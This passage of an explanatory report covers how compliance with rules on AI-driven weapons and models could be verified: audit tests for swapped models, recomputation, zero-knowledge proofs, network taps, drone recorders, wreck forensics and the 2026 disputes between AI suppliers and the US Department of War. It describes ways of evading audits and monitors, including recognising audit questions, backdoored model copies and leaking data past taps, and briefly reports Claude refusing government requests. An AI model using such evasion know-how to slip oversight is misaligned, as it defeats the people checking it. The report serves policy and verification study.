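- **Size of the program.** The dictionary has to cover nearly everything the program normally does. Khan and colleagues point out that twenty nested yes-or-no decisions already give 1,048,576 possible paths. They left processors with several cores to future research.
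- **Weights.** The emissions depend mainly on which instructions the processor carries out. A network does the same multiplications in the same order whatever its weights are, so the owner could probably retrain the recogniser without changing the pattern much.
- **Timing.** Code that never runs emits nothing. If the drone chooses its own targets only after ten seconds without a radio link, the sensor might notice nothing unusual until the drone is already attacking, when it has no link over which to warn anyone.

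A sensor might work on the checkpoint if the checkpoint runs one short program on its own small, slow chip, which is close to what Khan and colleagues tested. The 99% figure is weak evidence of how well a sensor would work on the rest of the drone.

### Testing for a swapped model

Many AI systems run in data centres, so their users never have the hardware. An employer might rent a model that passed an audit, or an army might use one to suggest targets. The provider could then replace the model overnight, perhaps just to save money.

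An auditor who has a copy of the approved model can compare its answers with those of the model in use. Language models' answers are partly random, so the auditor has to compare how often each answer appears. For example, if the approved model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time and the replacement 50% of the time, the auditor could ask the question 100 times and report a swap if 60 or fewer answers are "yes". This test would wrongly flag the approved model or miss the replacement about 2% of the time each. If the auditor asked 400 times and set the limit at 240, both error rates would fall below one in 10,000.

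Real differences are often smaller. If the replacement said "yes" 69% of the time, the auditor would need tens of thousands of answers to tell it from the approved model. A copy of the approved model with a secret trigger might give the same answers to every question the auditor thinks of. The provider could also detect likely audit questions, as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests, and send them to the approved model.

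### Recomputing a sample

The auditor can counter that trick by checking answers the system has already given to real users. The provider records each question and answer and gives the auditor hashes of them, so it can't rewrite them later. The auditor picks some at random, runs the approved model on the same questions and compares the results. The provider doesn't know which answers the auditor will pick, so every answer from a swapped model carries some risk of detection.

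Rounding can make the two results differ even if the provider is honest, as it can in checks on training data. Cankaya argues that the auditor can reproduce the rounding exactly if the provider records the type of chip, the weights, how it divided the work among chips, the software versions, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment. Without an exact match, the auditor has to allow some tolerance. According to Cankaya, the auditor can still use existing statistical checks to determine with high confidence whether the declared model produced a text.

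If a check always detects an answer from a swapped model, 300 checks have a 95% chance of catching a provider that swaps the model for 1% of requests, just as with altered drones in a fleet. In Cankaya's calculation, the chance falls to 26% if the provider swaps it for only 0.1% of requests. The size of the data centre doesn't affect these percentages.

False alarms matter too, because the auditor would run these checks every day. If hardware faults corrupt one honest answer in a million, an auditor who checks 11,000 answers a day will see a false mismatch about every three months. An owner who cheats could then blame a real mismatch on a hardware fault. Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on how they will investigate mismatches, with the owner disclosing more at each step until they can tell a fault from a violation.

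Recomputation shows which model produced an answer, but not whether the use was allowed. In the call centre, it could confirm that the approved voice model scored a recording for anger, but it could not identify the speaker.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

An auditor who recomputes answers needs the weights, or at least a secure place to run them. A zero-knowledge proof would remove that need. The owner proves a statement of the form

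"I know weights w such that C(x, w) = y"

where C is the model's calculation, x is the question and y is the answer. The proof can also show that w matches the hash from the inspection. The auditor learns that the statement is true and nothing more about the weights.

To make such a proof, the owner breaks the calculation into a huge number of small equations and makes a commitment that, like a hash, fixes every number in them. In a typical method, the auditor checks the equations all at once by choosing a random multiplier for each one and asking for the total of the errors, each times its multiplier. If all the equations hold, the total is zero. If even one is false, the total will almost certainly not be zero, because the owner committed to the numbers before learning the multipliers. Further random numbers hide anything the answers might otherwise reveal.

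Making these proofs takes far more computation than running the model. Cankaya gives figures for two systems. One, ZKML, needed about an hour on 128 processor cores and a terabyte of memory to prove a single run of a model with 81 million weights. The other system, zkLLM, was designed for language models and runs on AI chips. In 2024 it took 803 seconds on one chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed a text of 2,048 tokens. At that rate, one chip could produce about 108 proofs a day.

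Cankaya argues that this is already fast enough for random sampling. He imagines a company with 200,000 AI chips that handles 17 billion requests a day. With 100 of those chips set aside for proofs, it could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day. If none of them broke the rule, one could conclude with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of that day's requests did. For a model 100 times larger, he expects each proof to take ten times as long, extrapolating from how zkLLM's proving time grew over a range of smaller models.

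The sampling argument is convincing for a rule against large-scale misuse, but 0.028% of 17 billion is still almost five million requests a day. An army could use a forbidden model to choose a few hundred targets with only a tiny fraction of those requests.

Zero-knowledge proofs work with whole numbers, while AI chips work with rounded fractions, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. The auditor must either accept small differences or have the proof reproduce the chips' rounding, which nobody has yet done efficiently.

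For the drone, a proof could show that the approved recogniser gave a certain picture a score of 0.93, but not that the picture came from the drone's camera or that the drone waited for its operator before firing.

### Combining the methods

Because each method can be evaded, researchers working on treaties combine several. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for very large AI projects. The first is security features inside the chips, such as attestation. Two more are outside the chips: taps that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use, to check that the declared work accounts for all the computation. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues designed each layer so that a complete version could verify compliance by itself, so a cheat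 would have to beat all six.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts more weight on physical access. Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, whereas most of the other methods it covers need years of research. It argues that states willing to grant more access can often do without the missing technology. For example, without seeing any code, inspectors could check and restrict the cables leaving a group of 128 chips so that the group can answer questions but can't usefully join a large training run.

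Cankaya assumes that rival states will never trust each other's chips. He has good reason to, because researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. The only parts of his design that both sides must trust are simple enough to inspect, such as a glass splitter that sends the same light signal down two fibres.

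The system would work roughly as follows:

1. Taps on the data centre's network cables hash everything that goes in and out. Both sides receive the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
2. The verifying state picks some hashes at random, and the owner feeds the matching data into a sealed room inside the data centre.
3. Three separate computers in the room recompute the work and check it against the rules. The owner trusts one of them, the verifying state another, and a third party the last.
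4. A result leaves the room only if all three agree. Both sides see exactly what leaves.

The owner's computer would refuse to confirm a message that contained secrets, and the verifying state's computer would refuse to confirm a false pass. Each refusal could leak one bit, so the two sides would have to agree on how many refusals to tolerate. The owner might also try to get data past the taps, for instance by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep such leaks below a few thousand bits per second, but not to stop them altogether.

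His paper is a working draft, and nobody has built the whole system. Many of the parts can already be bought, and stock exchanges already use network taps to keep records for regulators. He wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

| Method | State of readiness | How an owner might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing software on site | Works now | Reinstall the approved software before the visit |
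| Remote attestation | On sale, and useful against attacks through software | Open the machine and extract the key |
| Emission monitoring | Works in the laboratory on small devices | Change only the weights, or hide in the noise |
| Comparing answers with the approved model | Works now for large differences | Recognise the auditor's questions |
| Recomputing a sample of answers | The calculation works, but rival states have no shared place to run it | Break the rule too rarely for the sample to catch |
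| Zero-knowledge proofs | Feasible for samples from mid-sized models | The same |
| Network taps between rival states | Parts exist, but no complete system | Send data past the taps |
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | Could start now | Use a site that inspectors don't know about |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Could start now | Involve few people, and choose loyal ones |

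The methods that rival states could use on each other today depend mostly on people inspecting sites or telling what they know. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical layers until much more research is done. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how effective the human layers would be, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

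### A second system

If everything in the table worked perfectly, an auditor could be sure that the declared drones run the approved software and that the declared data centre runs the approved model, but the owner could still have undeclared drones or data centres.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the verification of AI agreements into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Records of sales and ownership help but also have gaps. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another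 1.1 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

Tracking chips from the factory is more promising than searching for buildings, because very few companies can make the most advanced chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking for the same reason. If the tracking works, inspectors only have to search for chips that existed before the agreement.

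None of these methods would find a forbidden drone. Koopmanschap and Barten leave ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards out of their analysis, and a small recogniser can run on either. A million drone computers drawing 10 watts each would together use as much power as the smallest data centre that satellites reliably detect. The owner could also hide a second computer inside a declared drone, though an inspector who opened the drone might find it.

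A civilian owner can use a second system just as easily. The call centre could show an auditor its approved software, with matching hashes and valid attestations, while sending a copy of every call to another company that scores the employees' anger. The auditor would discover this only by tracing where the call centre sends its recordings.

A treaty could require every armed drone to carry a registered number. A single unregistered drone would then prove a violation without anyone having to examine its software, but somebody would have to find the drone. An army with 500 forbidden drones in an undeclared warehouse could let inspectors monitor all its other drones and hash their software without revealing the hidden ones.

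## Records and traces of actual use

An army gains little from hidden stocks of prohibited drones until it uses them in battle, where others can see what they do. Gubrud and Altmann's proposal focuses on that use. States would record every attack by a remotely operated weapon, and an international body would check afterwards that a human had controlled it. The state would have to prove that an operator decided on each attack, rather than prove that the weapon lacks a prohibited function.

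Altmann restated the scheme in 2024 with a few changes. He rejects live monitoring because it could interfere with military action and help the enemy. Inspectors would instead see the records once they no longer affect the fighting, months later but probably not much more than a year.

### One attack from order to inspection

Take the version of the drone that carries a small gun and survives its attacks. The army has registered it with the treaty body. The drone and the operator's console each contain a "glass box", a recorder whose hardware and software are public. The army keeps the recordings themselves, and the glass boxes keep only times and hashes. An attack might go like this:

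| Time | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:05 | The recogniser draws boxes around three soldiers | The console records the operator's screen, the operator's hands and every command |
| 14:03:19 | The operator touches the soldier on the left | The same recording continues, with codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander |
| 14:03:24.0 | The operator orders the drone to fire | The console's glass box notes the time |
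| 14:03:24.4 | The gun fires | The drone's glass box detects the shot, notes the time and stores a hash of the drone's own data |
| 14:03:27 | The recording of this attack ends | The console's glass box hashes it, and sends the hash and the time of the order to the drone's glass box |
| Three weeks later | Inspectors visit the base | They copy the hashes and times from both boxes, and check that the boxes work |
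| Eight months later | The treaty body asks for the recording | The army hands it over, and inspectors hash it and compare the result with their copy |

If the hashes match, nobody has altered the recording since a few seconds after the shot. The order also has to come before the shot. If the gun had fired at 14:03:23.6, the operator's order could not have caused it. The console's hash in the drone's glass box shows that the two were in contact at about that time. These checks depend on accurate clocks, because an error of half a second could make this permitted attack look like a violation, or hide a real one.

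Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. They suggest storing the identity codes in physical keys that the operator and the commander must each keep safe. The weapon wouldn't work without these keys.

In 2013 Gubrud and Altmann wanted the treaty body to request records of attacks only when it had good reason to suspect a violation. By 2024 Altmann had added random requests, which should deter more cheating because armed forces can't tell which attacks they will have to account for. He expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks.

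A thief who stole the treaty body's whole database would learn when and how often each console attacks, because each hash comes with a time and from a known console. Gubrud and Altmann say the thief would get only gibberish, but that is true only of the hashes themselves. The leak would probably do little harm, since the enemy was the target of most of those attacks.

### How an army could cheat

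A recording with a matching hash could still have been misleading when it was made. Suppose the forbidden drone picks a soldier as its target by itself and signals the console, where a conscript has orders to touch whichever box lights up. The recording would show a person giving the order at the right time, even though the drone chose the target. An army could also have software generate the video without using a conscript at all.

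The scheme makes staging harder. Because the glass box hashes the recording within seconds, the army can't wait to see which attacks cause a scandal and then film a better version. It has to stage every attack that inspectors might pick, and the picture on the screen has to match the drone's data. A camera inside the glass box would make generated video much harder to pass off as real, but wouldn't expose the conscript. Inspectors might learn more by interviewing him. Altmann acknowledges that cheating and countermeasures still need systematic study.

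A real operator who approves everything is harder to classify, because the treaty has to define how much thought a selection requires. Once it does, inspectors can use the recorded times of the orders as evidence. If a console sends 40 orders in ten minutes, the operator has an average of 15 seconds for each attack, and inspectors can see this without requesting any recordings. But the scheme records only attacks. If the operator rejects one of the drone's suggestions, no glass box stores anything, so inspectors who see 40 approvals can't tell whether the operator rejected 200 suggestions or none. The treaty could fix this by requiring the console to record rejected suggestions too.

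Jamming can make an honest army's records look like a violator's. Suppose the operator orders the attack at 14:03:24, a jammer cuts the link a second later and the gun fires a second after that. The console's hash never reaches the drone, so the drone's glass box has the same gap as one on a drone that chose its own target after losing contact. Inspectors would have to rely on the console's record of an order two seconds before the shot, and on pictures showing that the drone shot the soldier the operator had selected. The treaty would also need a limit on how old an order can be, like the expiry time in the checkpoint's code. If the console sent a first hash as soon as the operator selected the target, instead of waiting until after the shot, the drone would usually have it before the jamming started.

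The drone in the main example carries an explosive and destroys its own glass box when it hits the target. For such weapons, Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station before the attack, and that the station compute and store both hashes. Inspectors would then depend entirely on equipment the army controls, with no separate clock on the weapon to confirm when it attacked. The record would also end with the last transmission. If that came three seconds before impact, a drone flying at 20 metres per second would cover the last 60 metres unrecorded, far enough to switch to another soldier. Altmann lists rules for these weapons among the work still to do. This gap matters because cheap drones that explode on impact are the kind an army could convert in large numbers.

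An unregistered drone leaves no hash, so random checks can't catch it, because inspectors pick from the list of hashes. Somebody would first have to report the attack. The treaty body could then ask the army which hash belongs to that attack, and an army that can't name one would have to explain why. The army could still deny that the drone was its own, which may be hard to refute if both sides fly similar models.

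Gubrud and Altmann argued in 2013 that powerful autonomous weapons, especially swarms that attack major weapon systems, would need a lot of development and testing, which states would struggle to hide. They also wanted national laws to require soldiers and citizens to report violations. The argument about testing is still reasonable for a swarm that hunts tanks, but less so for a small drone that needs only a purchased person detector and a few lines of code.

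### Wrecks, reaction times and swarms

Inspectors therefore need evidence that doesn't come from the operator. Altmann suggests collecting witness reports and searching the internet. Kallenborn would make outside evidence central to verification. Arms controllers have traditionally monitored how states produce and acquire weapons, but he wants them to establish how states use autonomous weapons in combat, during the fighting or afterwards.

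Armies that use millions of drones lose them in similar numbers, and investigators can collect the wrecks. Kallenborn lists flight logs, altitude data, images and video among what they may recover. If the example drone's log showed that the radio link had been dead for ten minutes when the software first detected the soldier, that would be strong evidence that no operator picked him. Organisations such as Conflict Armament Research already trace drone components to their origins, but finding out who chose a target is much harder.

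Investigators can often compare a commercial drone with published reference data on its parts and software, but they have no such reference for a military drone. Its owner may also have encrypted the memory or fitted a self-destruct device. Enemy soldiers are the most likely to reach a wreck first, and they have a motive to tamper with it. Gubrud and Altmann's hashes could help rule out tampering. If the data from a captured drone match a hash that the treaty body already holds, the captors can't have altered them.

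A drone's reaction time can also show that software ordered a movement, if a sensor or camera is pointed at the drone. People need about a quarter of a second to react to something they see, and the video and the command both take time to travel. If a soldier steps out from behind a wall and the drone turns towards him within a tenth of a second, no operator ordered that turn. But the operator may have selected the soldier before he went behind the wall, in which case the software was only tracking him.

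The owner can also hide a fast reaction by programming the drone to wait two seconds. The delay sacrifices much of the advantage if the army wanted autonomous drones for their speed, but very little if it wanted them because they keep working under jamming.

The number of drones in an attack is another clue. If an operator needs t seconds to select each target and N drones attack within T seconds, the army needs at least

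N × t / T

operators. With 15 seconds per target, 300 drones that attack over ten minutes need only eight operators. If all 300 attack within 30 seconds, they need 150, which begins to look implausible. Altmann would be suspicious of a swarm that splits into many independent groups, because each group would need people to control it.

Kallenborn points out that large numbers have an innocent explanation if the army programmed the drones to follow fixed satellite-navigation routes. The army would then have chosen the targets before launch, so it didn't have to select them within those 30 seconds. Whether the drones adapt is therefore a better sign. If a tank drives away after the launch and the drone still hits the place where it stood, the drone was probably following coordinates. If the drone searches the area and attacks a different tank, either an operator redirected it or the software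 chose the new target.

Investigators can also look for evidence beyond the battlefield. Kallenborn mentions intercepted orders, and the doctrine and training that any army needs before it can use a new weapon. He treats most of this evidence as context that makes a claim more or less plausible. The evidence also depends on how much the state reveals.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 case shows how inadequate outside evidence can be. In March 2021, a United Nations panel reported on fighting in Libya the year before. Kallenborn quotes the report as saying that a Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers.

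The report is evidence that forces in Libya had this drone and attacked retreating soldiers with it, but it doesn't establish that the software picked those soldiers. A human pilot with a camera can also hunt people down. "Engaged" covers only the last step of an attack, and "remotely" could mean either from a distance or by remote control. If it means by remote control, the drone was not acting autonomously.

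Ismail Demir, then the head of Turkey's defence industry agency, denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in this way, though he had an obvious interest in protecting the reputation of a Turkish export. He acknowledged that Turkish drones could have the technology. That would come close to admitting a violation of a ban on the capability, but it leaves open whether anyone violated a ban on its use.

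Later scholars haven't settled whether autonomous weapons were used in Libya. Altmann wrote in 2024 that early models "may have been used" there, and a year later Kallenborn still called the panel's account an allegation. Neither cites a flight log, a radio recording or an operator's video from the attack. Gubrud and Altmann's scheme might have supplied the video if Libya's warring parties had joined a treaty and kept to it. But the Kargu-2 explodes on impact, so its record would have had the same gap as the example drone's.

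### What the suppliers said in 2026

The company that supplies the AI might also notice a violation. In 2026 the US Defense Department (which the administration now calls the Department of War) argued publicly with its suppliers about autonomous weapons, so their positions are unusually well documented.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed in 2025 to develop military prototypes of their models. That autumn the Department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

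Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote on 26 February that these weapons, which take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets, might prove critical for national defence, but that current AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy.

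Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the Department must have unrestricted access for every lawful purpose, and accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk.

OpenAI reached its own agreement the same day. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists as a red line that nobody may use OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract clause it quotes is narrower, barring the Department from using the system to direct such weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Department's directive permits such weapons and is vague about human judgment, so how often its policy requires human control is debatable. OpenAI says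 that the contract applies today's laws and policies even if they change later, but the quoted text gives the directive's date only in the sentence about testing.

Google's contract, signed in April, does name the function. According to The Next Web, it says the system should not be used for "autonomous weapons (including target selection) without appropriate human oversight and control", which again leaves open what counts as appropriate.

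None of these clauses shows how the Department uses the models. OpenAI makes the stronger claim that running the model in the cloud will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". Whether a supplier can verify this depends on where the model runs.

### What a supplier can see

A supplier can in principle see every request and answer in its own cloud, and run classifiers that flag suspicious ones. OpenAI says it will do this and will involve staff with security clearances. It doesn't explain what the classifiers record, or what its staff may do when one flags something.

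Even a supplier who reads every request and answer sees only what goes into and comes out of the model. Suppose a drone unit sends thousands of aerial pictures and asks which people in them are armed. The requests look the same whether an analyst studies the answers or a program forwards them to drones as targets. To tell the difference, the supplier would have to see what happens to the answers after they leave the cloud.

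OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the weapon, and its contract doesn't provide one. This is a good argument about a drone that has to keep working without a radio link. But a model in a data centre can select targets before launch and leave the flying to simpler software. A drone with a working link could also send the model pictures during flight. Running the model only in the cloud therefore rules out some autonomous weapons but doesn't stop it from selecting targets.

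A supplier may be unable to see any use of its system on a classified network that the customer controls. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic can't read the Department's prompts to Claude, and can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Department has deployed it. The Department's version includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene. The company's ban on autonomous warfare was therefore "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

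These findings helped Anthropic in court because the Department had justified the designation partly by claiming that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But they make an auditor's job harder, because a supplier can't remotely check what a customer does with a model if it has no way to interfere with that model remotely.

Anthropic apparently heard about one operation, but not from a technical monitor. According to the Department, an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in the operation. Amodei later told the Department that the company had no objection to that use. The Department still listed the executive's question among its reasons for treating Anthropic as a risk, which could discourage other suppliers from asking.

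A supplier can also train a model to refuse certain tasks, and the refusals stay in the weights wherever the model runs. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped resolve the problem. Refusals can prevent some violations, but they don't alert anyone outside the network that a user tried. They also work only if the model recognises the task, and it may not recognise that it is choosing whom to kill if the prompt is "rank these boxes by confidence".

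Customers may not accept a model that refuses requests. Biddle obtained a contract document, described in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), in which the Pentagon sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own safety settings.

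If the model runs on the weapon, the supplier sees only what the army chooses to send back. The supplier might learn something from fault reports or from engineers who repair the drones, but an army that has broken a rule can withhold the incriminating logs. The example drone may have no supplier to ask, because its owner could have downloaded the recogniser for free.

Suppliers also have reasons not to look for prohibited use. The 2025 contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth up to $200 million, and Anthropic says its designation has cost it billions in lost business. In August the California court struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld another, under a different law, by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found it reasonable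 to designate Anthropic after it refused to allow its products in autonomous weapons. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to do so.

The Department's network may hold better evidence than any supplier does, since its monitor already scores each prompt. Gubrud and Altmann's method would also suit these records. The network could hash every prompt and answer in real time and give the hashes to an outside body, which could later request a sample of the originals. An auditor could then check whether the model had proposed a particular target, but would still need the record from the operator's console to determine whether a person chose the target.
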